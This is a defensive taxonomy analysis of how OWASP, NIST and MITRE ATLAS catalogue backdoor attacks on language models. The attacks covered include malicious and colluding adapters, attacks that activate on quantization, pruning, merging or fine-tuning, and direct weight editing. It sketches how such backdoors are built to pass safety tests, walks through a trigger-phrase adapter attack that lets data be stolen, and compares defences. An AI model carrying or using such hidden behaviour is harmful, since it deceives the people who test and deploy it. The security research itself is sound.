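| Pruning | backdoor defences for predictive AI | a way to clean a model |
| Distillation | attacks that alter a model's input | a defence that an attack overcame |
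| LoRA | the title of a cited paper on quantized models | part of the name "QLoRA" |
| Adapters | not mentioned | – |
| Model merging | not mentioned | – |

NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model after a backdoor is found. Egashira and colleagues later showed that pruning can activate harmful behaviour, and Gloaguen and colleagues showed the same for fine-tuning. These findings don't make NIST's advice wrong, because pruning to remove a backdoor generally targets suspicious parts of a network, while pruning for compression removes the weights that seem to matter least. But NIST mentions pruning only as a remedy. It warns elsewhere that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety measures, but not that either operation could activate behaviour that somebody hid in the model.

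Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers often use it to make a smaller model. NIST mentions only defensive distillation, which was meant to protect image classifiers from altered inputs, and reports that an attack by Carlini and Wagner defeated it. NIST doesn't discuss whether a distilled model can inherit hidden behaviour.

NIST's general wording covers adapters. The supply chain section lists the "integration or adaptation" of other people's models among the new kinds of dependency in AI, and model poisoning (NISTAML.051) covers the malicious change itself. That category therefore includes backdoored adapters, backdoored models merged with clean ones, the pruning attack, and the attack that fine-tuning activates. Colluding adapters fit more loosely because NIST describes a model that is malicious by design, while each of these adapters behaves normally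 when used alone.

### What changed between editions

The catalogue began as a draft that NIST (2019) released in October 2019. NIST replaced it with the first public draft of AI 100-2 on 8 March 2023, then published the finished edition in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025. When NIST announced the current edition, it said it had updated and restructured the part on generative AI.

In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues covered deserialization in the supply chain section. Deserialization rebuilds an object from a saved file, and a malicious pickle file can run its code during this process. The 2025 supply chain section doesn't mention deserialization, probably because NIST now covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves those that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies. HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion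 bot, which OWASP includes, would have fitted the 2024 edition better.

The narrower scope suits quantized, merged and adapter-based models, because the danger there lies in the weights. But NIST's supply chain section alone no longer covers both unsafe files and unsafe weights.

The sentence about malicious quantization must be new in the 2025 edition, since the paper it cites dates from May 2024. NIST therefore included a laboratory result within a year, without waiting for anyone to use it against a real victim. OWASP has been slower, with no known mention of the attack as of August 2026.

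Timing also explains some of what NIST leaves out. The pruning attack and the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues came out after March 2025, so NIST could not have included them. It could have included *BadMerging* or the first version of *LoRATK*, both from 2024. But Vassilev and colleagues write that the report is "not intended to provide an exhaustive survey" of a field with more than 11,354 papers since 2021 on a single preprint server. Their reference list has about 450 entries. They aimed to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, and attacks on merges were not yet widely studied or well known.

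In slides from 2025, Vassilev describes the report as "maintained annually", lists a future edition without a date, and asks for information about new attacks and terminology. In early December 2026, more than 20 months after the current edition appeared, NIST's web page for it still listed no successor.

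## Where does MITRE ATLAS put these attacks?

ATLAS describes attacks one step at a time, so a malicious adapter or a tampered model appears as a chain of entries. It has identifiers for altering a model, publishing it and getting a victim to load it, but none specific to quantization, pruning, merging or adapters. A phrase about "deployment conditions", in an entry MITRE last revised on 31 July 2026, comes closest to describing a compression-activated attack.

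Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the same totals that Expel counted in August, including 101 techniques. The website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2021). Many older documents cite AML.T0058 for publishing poisoned models, but the July 2026 release no longer has that identifier and lists the step under AML.T0115.001. The total can stay the same even when the techniques change. Release 2026.05 also had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), although three of the techniques in the July release are newer than that.

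### One attack, several techniques

Each ATLAS technique has a number such as AML.T0018, and its sub-techniques add three digits, as in AML.T0018.000. The AML prefix never changes, so T0018 alone identifies the technique.

Analysts use ATLAS techniques to record the steps of an attack in order. Sundar (2026) describes an example in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. A team at MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team matched the events to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow of each attack. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint should stop several attacks at once.

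Each technique also has a maturity level, which records the strongest evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. The table shows the techniques that matter most for altered models.

| Technique | What happens | Maturity |
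|---|---|---|
| T0018.000, Poison AI Model | the attacker changes the weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| T0018.001, Modify AI Model Architecture | the attacker adds or removes layers or other processing steps | Demonstrated |
| T0018.002, Embed Malware | the attacker hides malicious code in the model file | Realized |
| T0018.003, Modify Prompt Construction Logic | the attacker changes how the file assembles the text that the model receives | Demonstrated |
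| T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | the attacker uploads the model | Realized |
| T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | the victim obtains the model from outside | Realized |
| T0011.000, User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts | the victim loads or runs it | Realized |

Of the four ways to alter a model, ATLAS labels only embedded malware Realized. The last three rows have the same label, but each of them also covers files that contain malware, so their labels are not evidence that anyone has used malicious weights against a real victim.

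### What counts as manipulating a model

MITRE uses "poisoning" more broadly than OWASP did in 2025. T0018.000 covers editing a model's weights directly, training it on poisoned data, fine-tuning it further and otherwise interfering with its training. ATLAS therefore counts PoisonGPT as poisoning, whereas OWASP describes it as direct tampering. The broad definition also makes backdoored adapters easier to classify, because T0018.000 applies whether the attacker trained the backdoor in, as Lelle did, or added it by arithmetic, as in *LoRATK*.

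A separate technique, T0020, covers manipulating training data, including data that someone else will train on. Its current name is Training Data Poisoning, but older material may use another name. MITRE's defensive catalogue, D3FEND, has a page called *Poison Training Data* with the same number and a narrower definition.

D3FEND also has what seems to be an earlier version of the parent entry, T0018, *Manipulate AI Model*. The definition lists changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware. The July 2026 text adds that a manipulated model may behave as expected in ordinary use and turn malicious only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". This definition is general, but it fits both attacks unusually closely. Running a model in 4 bits is a deployment condition on any normal reading, and so is loading one adapter together with another. The entry therefore describes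 colluding adapters better than OWASP's warning about "a malicious LoRA adapter" does.

MITRE may well have been thinking instead of the instructions packaged with a model's weights, because it created T0018.003, which covers them, on the day of that revision. These instructions include the chat template, which arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the text that the model reads. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

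T0018.003 is also the only technique that mentions GGUF. Anyone who searches ATLAS for that format will find the template attack and could easily mistake it for the quantization attack in *Mind the Gap*, which uses the same kind of file. The two need different checks because a reviewer can inspect a chat template as text but can't find a compression-activated attack by reading the file.

ATLAS has a separate sub-technique, T0018.001, for changes to a model's structure, which NIST discusses under backdoor poisoning. It includes inserting a second, smaller network into the model's sequence of calculations so that certain inputs produce the result the attacker wants. That would cover a backdoor hidden in the structure of an ONNX file.

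### Publishing, downloading and loading

T0115.001 describes attackers who upload a new model or a "modified variant of a legitimate model". A dishonest quantizer who alters a good model while compressing it fits the second description. The entry doesn't cover an honest volunteer who quantizes a malicious model and shares the result, because the volunteer isn't an adversary.

In the download step, T0010.003, MITRE assumes that the victim will most often take an open model and fine-tune it on a smaller private dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues exploited this situation, but MITRE warns only that the downloaded file may contain malware or be the product of "some adversarial AI techniques". It doesn't mention that fine-tuning could activate the harm, or that many users download a quantized copy and run it without fine-tuning.

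The loading step, T0011.000, avoids the other two catalogues' confusion between malicious weights and malicious code. MITRE now states that an unsafe artifact can change the model's outputs or safety behaviour by using a feature the software supports on purpose, without exploiting a software flaw. Loading an adapter is such a feature. However, T0011.000 belongs to the Execution tactic, which MITRE still defines in terms of running malicious code.

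Two techniques from March 2026 describe how attackers gain trust before attacking. In a "rug pull" (T0109), they publish a harmless component, wait until people depend on it and then replace it with a malicious version. In "reputation inflation" (T0111), they use accounts with a genuine history and real downloads to make a component look safe. Both would work well with adapters, particularly where serving software fetches them automatically and the operator hasn't pinned the version.

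MITRE has also extended T0074, Masquerading, to attackers who take over a trusted name on a hub after its owner deletes or renames it. This resembles OWASP's scenario about the fake copy of WizardLM.

### Searching for the operations by name

The technique and mitigation texts don't mention quantization, pruning or converting a model from one file format to another. The closest they come to quantization is in the entry on hardware supply chains, which notes that models may be "optimized to operate on CPUs". "Compression" appears, but as a way to clean up a model's inputs. Model merging appears only in the title of a cited paper on training agents. The summaries of the first 31 case studies don't mention any of these operations either.

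Adapters appear in T0054, LLM Jailbreak. Most of that entry is about prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but it also covers changing the model itself through fine-tuning, targeted editing or the "addition of adapters". For adapters, MITRE cites a paper on using LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. For editing, it cites the paper that introduced ROME, the method used to make PoisonGPT.

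This entry, like fine-tuning circumvention in NIST's catalogue, mainly concerns attackers who want an unrestricted model, though it notes that people also share such models on public hubs. ATLAS therefore names adapters as a means of jailbreaking, while malicious adapters that target the people who use them fall under the general definitions in T0018, T0115 and T0011.

### PoisonGPT and two other cases

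MITRE labels each ATLAS case study an incident, or an exercise if researchers carried it out. PoisonGPT is an exercise, with Hugging Face's users as the target. In the July 2026 numbering, MITRE's summary of the case matches five techniques:

1. T0002.001, Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models, for obtaining the original.
2. T0018.000, Poison AI Model, for editing the weights.
3. T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models, for the upload.
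4. T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, for the download.
5. T0048, External Harms, for the misinformation.

This chain is a reading of the summary, and MITRE's own coding of the case may divide it differently.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face containing malware that gave the attacker remote control of a computer through a reverse shell. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, links the case to T0018.002, Embed Malware. Much of the attack chain would be the same as for PoisonGPT, since these attackers also published a malicious model on a hub for others to download. The important difference is in the second step, which is .002 instead of .000 because the harm is in code rather than in the weights.

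In the case study "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack", researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries, which are stores of packaged software, exposed on the internet by mistake. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and the packages contained over 1,000 AI models. MITRE has a sub-technique for this route, T0010.004, which refers readers to T0018 for changes to the model. The summary describes what attackers could have done but doesn't report that anyone altered a model.

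### A malicious adapter, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants to steal data from a company's chatbot, which uses a filter like the one in Lelle's experiment to screen incoming messages for prompt injection. The attacker decides to supply that filter. The table traces the attack and shows how well each ATLAS technique fits.

| Step | Closest technique | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker downloads the open model on which the filter will run | T0002.001, Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | yes |
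| They train an adapter that screens text well but passes anything beginning with a secret phrase | T0018.000, Poison AI Model | mostly; the definition is about a model's weights, and the base model's stay the same |
| They test the adapter on their own machine | T0042, Verify Attack | yes |
| They use an account with a good record on a public hub | T0111, AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | yes |
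| They upload the adapter | T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | mostly; the text doesn't mention adapters |
| The company downloads it | T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | mostly; the text is about base models |
| The company loads it on a genuine base model | T0011.000, Unsafe AI Artifacts | yes |
| The attacker sends the chatbot a malicious prompt that begins with the phrase | T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger | partly; listed for predictive AI only |
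| The filter lets the prompt through | T0015, Evade AI Model | yes |
| The prompt makes the chatbot reveal customers' data | T0051.000, LLM Prompt Injection: Direct, then T0057, LLM Data Leakage | yes |

Every step has at least a partial match, so ATLAS can describe the whole campaign, including the theft at the end. But the technique IDs would be the same if the attacker had published a complete poisoned model instead of an adapter, so anyone deciding which file to remove can't tell from the IDs alone that an adapter was involved.

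The trigger is the weakest match. MITRE describes T0043.004 as adding a "perceptual trigger" to the data a model receives, and lists it only for predictive AI. The filter barely qualifies, because it classifies text as safe or unsafe, although it runs on a language model. Liu and Yan's agents, which misbehaved when the input contained a chosen phrase, would not qualify. No other technique clearly covers sending a secret phrase to a backdoored LLM.

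If the company had instead merged a backdoored model with two clean ones, the chain would contain the same techniques for poisoning, publishing and downloading, but no technique for the merge.

Compression-activated attacks leave a more serious gap. The attacker's work fits T0018.000 and T0115.001, but the harm first appears when an honest user quantizes the model, and ATLAS mostly records what attackers do. The main exception is User Execution, which covers actions by the victim. MITRE's definition includes users who load, execute or "otherwise use" an unsafe artifact, and quantizing a model could count as using it. But many GGUF files are quantized by a volunteer and run by someone else, and that reading leaves the volunteer's step without an entry in the attack chain.

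### What evidence a technique needs

ATLAS uses its Feasible level to include attacks known only from research papers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* also describes ATLAS as relying on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations, but a strict reading of that standard would exclude these research-only attacks. In the July 2026 release, 18 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques are Feasible, 92 are Demonstrated and 68 are Realized. One of the 18 is T0024.000, in which an attacker determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

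Compression-activated attacks would meet that standard easily, since several research groups have made them work on many models. The same is true of colluding adapters and backdoors that survive a merge. For these attacks to reach Demonstrated, someone would probably have to show them on a real hub with a harmless payload, as Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT. ATLAS could therefore include these attacks even if they have had no victims.

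The levels are only a rough guide to the evidence. MITRE still marks phishing with deepfakes (T0052.001) as Feasible, although it cites real cases in the same entry, including a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million.

### What MITRE has added since 2025

The creation and revision dates in the July 2026 release show when the relevant wording arrived.

| Date | Change | Relevance to altered models |
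|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | new: T0018.002, Embed Malware | separates malicious code from malicious weights |
| April 2025 | new: T0076, Corrupt AI Model | covers damaging a malicious file so that scanners can't read it |
| March 2026 | new: T0109 and T0111 | describe how attackers build trust in a component before or after publishing it |
| July 2026 | new: T0018.003 | covers altered chat templates, including those in GGUF files |
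| July 2026 | new: T0115 | brings poisoned datasets, models and agent tools under one number |
| July 2026 | revised: T0018 and T0011.000 | cover harm that depends on deployment conditions or needs no malicious code |

Most of the other additions to ATLAS cover different attacks. MITRE devoted much of its October 2025 update to AI agents, adding techniques for finding out how an agent is set up and for stealing data through its tools. The July 2026 release contains 33 entries that date from 2026. Of these, 13 apply only to agents, and none introduces a new way to change a model's weights.

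MITRE's attack simulations, which let defenders practise against realistic threats, reflect the same priorities. Cunningham reports that the first scenarios included prompt injection against companies' chatbots. This is a sensible place to start, because attackers are most visibly active against agents and chatbots. That focus probably explains the missing entries better than any rule about evidence does.

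## Which attacks does each catalogue name, and which does none of them name?

None of the seven attacks in the table below has its own identifier in any of the three catalogues. Three are named in the text of at least one catalogue: the backdoored adapter, the quantization-activated attack and direct editing of weights. The other four are not named in any, but all seven fall under some general definition, so the gap is mostly in naming.

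The column headings give the closest identifier in each catalogue, and each cell gives the level of coverage and the wording that comes nearest.

| Attack | OWASP, LLM03:2025 | NIST, NISTAML.051 | ATLAS, T0018.000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter | named: malicious LoRA adapters | general: "maliciously designed models" | general: poisoned models |
| Poisoned model in a merge | general: hidden backdoors in pre-trained models | general: backdoors that outlast later training | general: poisoned models |
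| Colluding adapters | general, loosely: malicious LoRA adapters | general, loosely: "maliciously designed models" | general: harm limited to some contexts (parent entry, T0018) |
| Quantization-activated attack | general: hidden malicious features | named, but in Section 4.2.4, which has no identifier | general: harm under some "deployment conditions" (T0018) |
| Pruning-activated attack | general: hidden malicious features | general: "maliciously designed models" | general: "deployment conditions" (T0018) |
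| Backdoor activated by fine-tuning | general: hidden malicious features | general: "maliciously designed models" | general: poisoned models |
| Direct editing of weights | named: "direct model tampering" | named: attacks that "directly modify the trained ML model" | named: "directly manipulating its weights" |

The closest identifiers are the same in every row, so an incident record that lists LLM03:2025, NISTAML.051 and AML.T0018.000 could describe any of the seven attacks. A reader couldn't tell whether to look for an edited fact, a pair of adapters or a file that is harmless until somebody quantizes it.

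The OWASP column uses the 2025 wording. If the 2026 poisoning entry covers corrupted model files, as HackerDNA's summary suggests, an analyst would have two OWASP entries to choose from, but neither would distinguish the seven attacks from one another.

Two of the grades are debatable. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, a copy of the T0018.000 definition, lists direct manipulation first among the methods and says the change may affect only certain "topics, concepts, or facts". That describes ROME well, so one could argue that direct editing has its own identifier in ATLAS. But that identifier also covers training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show on its own that anyone edited the weights directly.

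The other debatable grade is for poisoned merges. OWASP's warning about shared merging services covers a hijacked service, not a bad model in a normal merge, but a generous reader would say it names the attack. Raising this grade would cut the number of unnamed attacks from four to three.

OWASP names malicious adapters but not the quantization attack, while NIST does the reverse. The official cross-references between the catalogues don't fill these gaps. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. These include ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and the generative AI profile AI 600-1, but not AI 100-2, the NIST document that names the quantization attack.

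### An honest last step and an unchanged file

In a quantization-activated attack, an innocent user performs the last step by quantizing the model. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* allows for attacks that are incomplete on delivery, saying that the attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to complete them. This implies that the attacker returns. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the attacker has no control over the model after releasing it and that the user unknowingly activates the attack.

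A second difficulty is that "tampered" and "compromised" both suggest that somebody changed a good original. Here the file is exactly what its author released, so its hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) will match and any signature will be valid. The supplier is the attacker, unlike in OWASP's two adapter scenarios, where the attacker compromises or infiltrates a supplier. NIST's phrase "maliciously designed models" works best because it doesn't require an earlier, clean version.

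In a rug pull, the attacker replaces a harmless component with a malicious update. According to MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, people often scrutinise a component most closely when they first consider it. Rug pulls and compression-activated attacks both get past that scrutiny. After a rug pull, an investigator can find the change by comparing two versions of the published file. A compression-activated attack needs only one published version, and the change happens on the machine of whoever quantizes the model, so anyone who classified it as a rug pull would search the version history and find nothing wrong.

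The catalogues include delayed harm, but they usually describe it as triggered by an input, as in NIST's definition of a backdoor. In the D3FEND copy of T0020, the entry on poisoned training data, MITRE states that "data samples" containing a trigger later activate the hidden vulnerability. The one clear exception is the phrase about deployment conditions in T0018.

Even that phrase fits fine-tuning only loosely, because users normally fine-tune a model before they deploy it. T0018.000 is the better match for the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, since the attacker does manipulate the weights during training. MITRE writes that adversaries manipulate the weights to change a model's behaviour, "resulting in a poisoned model". The attack fits this definition if the change in behaviour only has to be the attacker's purpose, but not if the published model must already behave differently, because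 that model passes ordinary safety tests.

### Colluding adapters and the meaning of "malicious"

Each colluding adapter refuses harmful requests when used alone, so "malicious" can describe only its author's intent. Suppose a hub receives a complaint about the adapter that writes like Shakespeare. A reviewer loads it on the base model and closes the complaint after the model refuses some harmful requests. A complaint about the maths adapter would end the same way. Each review would be accurate for the adapter tested, but the complaint should have been about the two adapters used together.

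None of the three catalogues has an identifier for a harmful combination of files, although the wording of T0018 in ATLAS comes close.

Classifying by intention also means that adapters with the same behavior can be classified differently. Two strangers could, in principle, publish adapters that happen to weaken a model's safety training when someone loads them together. This would not be an attack, even if the adapters behaved exactly like a pair made by colluding attackers. A reviewer who has only the files can't tell whether the effect was intended.

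### Attacks that belong in more than one row

The disguised adapter built by Li and colleagues belongs in both the adapter and quantization rows. A tester who uses the full-precision base runs *W* + *BA*, the base weights plus the adapter. The user runs Q(*W*) + *BA*, where Q(*W*) is the quantized base. The two differ only by the rounding error, Q(*W*) − *W*. The attack depends on this error, which the attacker doesn't supply.

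OWASP therefore names one half of this attack and NIST the other. NIST's description of a harmful quantized LLM whose full-precision version seems benign fits the combination. But a reader would probably suspect the base model, which is harmless at either precision without the adapter.

*All-in-One* describes an even harder case, a single file that can turn harmful when the user quantizes it, prunes it or merges it with another model. All three operations move the weights, and an attacker can imitate each movement cheaply during training:

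- For quantization, they add random noise, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer.
- For pruning, they set the smallest weights to zero or drop whole blocks of the model at random.
- For merging, they shrink their own changes to the base model and add noise to represent the other model.

At each training step, the attacker rewards good behaviour in the unaltered model and harmful behaviour in the altered copies.

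Merging is the least predictable of the three, because the attacker doesn't know which model the user will choose. Suppose the base weight is 0.50, the attacker's is 0.54 and the other model's is 0.47. An equal merge gives 0.505, which is 0.035 below the attacker's weight. Halving the attacker's own change accounts for 0.02 of that drop, and the attacker can simulate it. The other 0.015 comes from the unknown model, so the attacker uses noise in its place.

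Zhan and colleagues tested 156 combinations of four models, three kinds of harmful behaviour and 13 transformations. In 137 of them, the attack worked at least 20% of the time after the transformation. That threshold is low, and some of these attacks would be much weaker than those described earlier. But the harmful behaviour also appeared after several compression methods that the attacked model had not been prepared for, which would not be expected of an attack built around exact rounding intervals.

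Given this result, a new catalogue entry would be better headed "deployment-time model transformations", the term Zhan and colleagues use for changes that people make to a trained model without training it further. If quantization, pruning and merging had separate identifiers, one malicious file would need all three, and the next popular compression method would not be covered. The broader heading would still leave out the attack that fine-tuning activates.

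A broader heading could cover any attack that an honest user completes by changing a model or combining it with something else. It would include quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and the colluding adapters. The merge row would have to be split, because the new heading would cover models that become harmful only when merged but not backdoors that already work before the merge and survive it.

The lack of a shared name may already be causing researchers to miss earlier work. Zhan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated similar attacks on merged LLMs, although *Merge Hijacking* had done so in 2025.

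### A missing name and missing coverage

A missing name mainly makes an attack hard to find and count. Suppose a company records 20 supply chain incidents in a year: 12 outdated libraries, five model files containing malware and three compression-activated attacks. All 20 go under LLM03:2025. If OWASP named compression-activated attacks in its text, staff could use a common term in their descriptions and search for it later. A separate identifier would let the company count the three cases without searching.

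Missing coverage is more serious, because a person who finds no matching definition may decide that nothing reportable has happened. Every attack in the table has a matching definition as a whole, but ATLAS lacks entries for some individual steps: merging the models, quantizing a model without knowing it is malicious, and sending a secret phrase to a backdoored chatbot. OWASP and NIST omit these steps too, but only ATLAS sets out to describe attacks step by step.

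### Safety lost by accident

Compression, merging and fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. However, one systematic study, as Li and colleagues summarise it, found that 4-bit quantization largely preserves a model's trustworthiness, though good scores on ordinary tasks can hide remaining risks. They also cite work showing that a different shortcut, approximating a model's intermediate calculations to save time, can weaken its safety training.

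*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* tested three merges of unaltered models as controls. Only the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers more often than both its parents, and its rate was just 3.1%. Harmless fine-tuning had a much larger effect in the control test by Gloaguen and colleagues, where it raised an ordinary Llama model's rate by about 20 percentage points. These tests covered a few small and medium-sized models and were not designed to compare the three operations, but they suggest that accidental damage from fine-tuning deserves more attention than accidental damage from merging.

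NIST leaves such accidents out on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues write that flaws which cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use" are beyond the report's scope. Every class in the index is a type of attack, including Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027), despite its name. The same is true of ATLAS, whose definitions typically begin with "Adversaries may".

However, NIST doesn't apply the rule strictly, since its section on quantized models includes weaknesses that nobody planted. These belong in a report on attacks because an attacker could exploit them. An attacker could also exploit a model that has lost some of its refusals, since it would be easier to get it to answer a dangerous request. NIST could therefore mention accidental loss of safety in that section without changing the report's scope.

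OWASP has less reason to leave out models that become less safe when a developer compresses them, because its list is about risks and already includes some that involve no attacker. LLM03:2025 covers unclear licences and models that nobody maintains any more, and LLM09:2025 covers false information produced by the model itself. The omission is a gap in OWASP's list, whereas for NIST and MITRE it mostly follows from what they set out to catalogue.

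Distinguishing attacks from vulnerabilities would help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines an attack as an intentional act and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger. By these definitions, a quantized model that has lost its refusals has a vulnerability whatever the cause, and a user can report it before finding out whether anyone planted it.

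That matters because the two cases look much the same to the user, who sees the developer's version refuse a request and the compressed copy answer it. The size of the change hints at whether it was an attack, since fine-tuning did far more damage to the model that Gloaguen and colleagues had prepared than to the ordinary one. But a weak attack could easily be mistaken for severe accidental damage.

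### Do lifecycle taxonomies do better?

Some researchers sort threats by the stage of a model's life at which they arise. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, use 32, grouped into four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They start a new stage wherever there is a significant change in who could attack, what files are exposed or how an attacker could reach them. They criticise NIST for dividing the lifecycle into only two phases.

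One of the 32 stages, Optimization (2.5), is dedicated to quantization, pruning and merging. Batzolis and colleagues describe two dangers at this stage. A model can seem benign at full precision but behave differently once quantized, and a backdoor can spread when someone averages the weights of several models. The table shows how well the two schemes cover the seven attacks.

| Attack | Batzolis and colleagues | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang |
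|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter | general: Acquisition (2.1) | named: packaging and supply chain |
| Poisoned model in a merge | named: Optimization (2.5) | general: packaging and supply chain |
| Colluding adapters | general, loosely: Acquisition (2.1) | general, loosely: packaging and supply chain |
| Quantization-activated attack | named: Optimization (2.5) | general: packaging and supply chain |
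| Pruning-activated attack | general: Optimization (2.5), which names pruning but not the attack | general: packaging and supply chain |
| Backdoor activated by fine-tuning | general: Acquisition (2.1) | general: packaging and supply chain |
| Direct editing of weights | general: Acquisition (2.1) | named: packaging and supply chain |

The scheme by Batzolis and colleagues covers compression and merging better than any of the three catalogues, but none of its 32 stages is about adapters, although adapters are far more common than merges. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list malicious adapters and tampered weights among the typical vulnerabilities of the packaging stage, and they describe a type of attacker who supplies adapters, fine-tuning data or model updates. But their lists of typical vulnerabilities don't include quantization, pruning or merging at any stage, so their scheme covers these seven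 attacks about as well as OWASP's 2025 edition does.

Neither scheme names the colluding adapters. Batzolis and colleagues come close with a stage called Multi-Model (4.9), which covers problems that arise only when several models interact. Their examples are malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another and information that leaks between customers through shared memory. Two adapters on one base model don't quite fit, because there is still only one model.

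Batzolis and colleagues place Optimization before signing and distribution, which suits a developer who quantizes a model and then releases it. But a user who downloads a full-precision model and quantizes it performs Optimization after distribution, which breaks that order. The simplest solution is to treat the download as Acquisition in a new lifecycle for the user. Optimization then comes just before Evaluation (2.6), so the user tests the compressed model, unlike the company in NIST's adoption diagram.

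A lifecycle stage still doesn't identify who is responsible. Batzolis and colleagues recognise four classes of attacker: outsiders, insiders, end users and supply chain intermediaries, which they define as hub operators and maintainers of software libraries. A volunteer who uploads a GGUF file stands between the developer and the user but is neither a hub operator nor a library maintainer, and an honest volunteer isn't an attacker. Stage 2.5 would therefore include both a malicious model that someone quantized in good faith and a good model that someone altered while quantizing it.

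## Does the heading change how anyone defends?

The heading affects which files and records a security team checks first. A team that treats a malicious adapter as a supply chain problem will ask who published it, while one that treats it as poisoning will ask what data went into it. Answering either question won't expose a quantization-activated attack or a pair of colluding adapters. Testing the model exactly as it will run is the control most likely to expose them. Such a test fits under any heading, but the catalogues recommend it only in general terms.

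### The controls under each heading

OWASP lists ten countermeasures for LLM03:2025, most of them about suppliers, software or files. It advises companies to vet their suppliers, patch old components, keep a signed inventory of what they use (usually called a software bill of materials), and download models only from sources they can verify, checking signatures and hashes. OWASP calls AI versions of this inventory "an emerging area".

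OWASP's ten countermeasures for LLM04:2025 are mostly about data. OWASP advises companies to record where their data came from and how it has changed, vet data vendors, and keep unverified data away from the model. It also advises them to watch the training loss, which measures the model's errors during training, for signs of poisoning.

OWASP has no separate entry for tampering. MITRE's recommendations for a manipulated model (T0018) include access controls on stored models, code signing and model validation.

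OWASP recommends red-teaming under both of its headings, so a company that followed either list in full would at least attack its own model before relying on it. The recommendations that differ between the two lists don't help much here. Data records and loss monitoring are meant for defenders who run the training themselves, but in both test cases the attacker trains in private and publishes only the weights.

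One of the poisoning countermeasures could set off an attack. OWASP suggests fine-tuning models on data specific to each use to make their outputs more accurate. That is sensible for a model that hasn't been tampered with, but fine-tuning also activates the harmful behaviour in the models built by Gloaguen and colleagues.

The table shows how the main controls would perform if the publisher had a good record and the attack needed no trigger phrase.

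| Control | Quantization-activated attack | Colluding adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash check | passes | passes for each adapter |
| Supplier vetting | probably passes | probably passes |
| Component inventory | finds affected systems after a warning, if it includes the quantization format | finds systems that use both adapters after a warning |
| Data records and training monitoring | cover only the user's own training | cover only the user's own training |
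| Access controls on stored models | no effect, because nobody breaks in | no effect, because nobody breaks in |
| Safety test of each downloaded file | passes | passes for each adapter |
| Safety test of the model as it will run | probably catches it | probably catches it |

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher calculates its hash and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The user recalculates the hash from the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If a single weight has changed since the publisher signed the file, the check fails.

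MITRE describes this limit accurately under Code Signing, which guarantees only that nobody has manipulated the model "after signing took place". Under a related control, Verify AI Artifacts, it recommends checking signatures to "ensure that unsafe AI models will not be introduced". That overstates what the check can do, because an attacker can sign an unsafe model.

In a quantization-activated attack, the full-precision file passes this check. The user then quantizes it, which produces a new file that the publisher's signature doesn't cover.

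With colluding adapters, the base model and both adapters can all have valid signatures. If the operator loads the adapters separately, the machine computes

*h* = *Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x*

The three signatures cover *W*, the first adapter and the second adapter. Nobody has signed their sum, which may not exist as a file.

Signatures are still worth checking because they stop an outsider from swapping a file on its way to the user. If somebody exposes one colluding adapter, investigators can also look for others signed with the same key. A company can also quantize the model, test the result, sign that copy itself and set its machines to run nothing else. OWASP's advice to use integrity checks on phones and other devices would work well after such a test, but without one, the checks could protect a harmful model from changes.

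### Testing the model as it will run

The full configuration includes the base model, the quantization method, every adapter and its strength, and any merge settings. Changing one of these can activate a dormant attack. None of the three catalogues is known to recommend testing them all together, but several pieces of advice come close.

| Source | Advice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM03:2025 | red-team a third-party model, especially for the planned use | a planned use is a task, such as answering customers, and doesn't specify a file format |
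| NIST AI 100-2 | keep monitoring quantized models | monitoring starts after users are exposed |
| MITRE, Validate AI Model (M0008) | test for backdoor triggers, including before a hub lists a model | a hub could test only the file it received |
| MITRE, Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022) | plan safety tests for a model after fine-tuning it | compression and merging |
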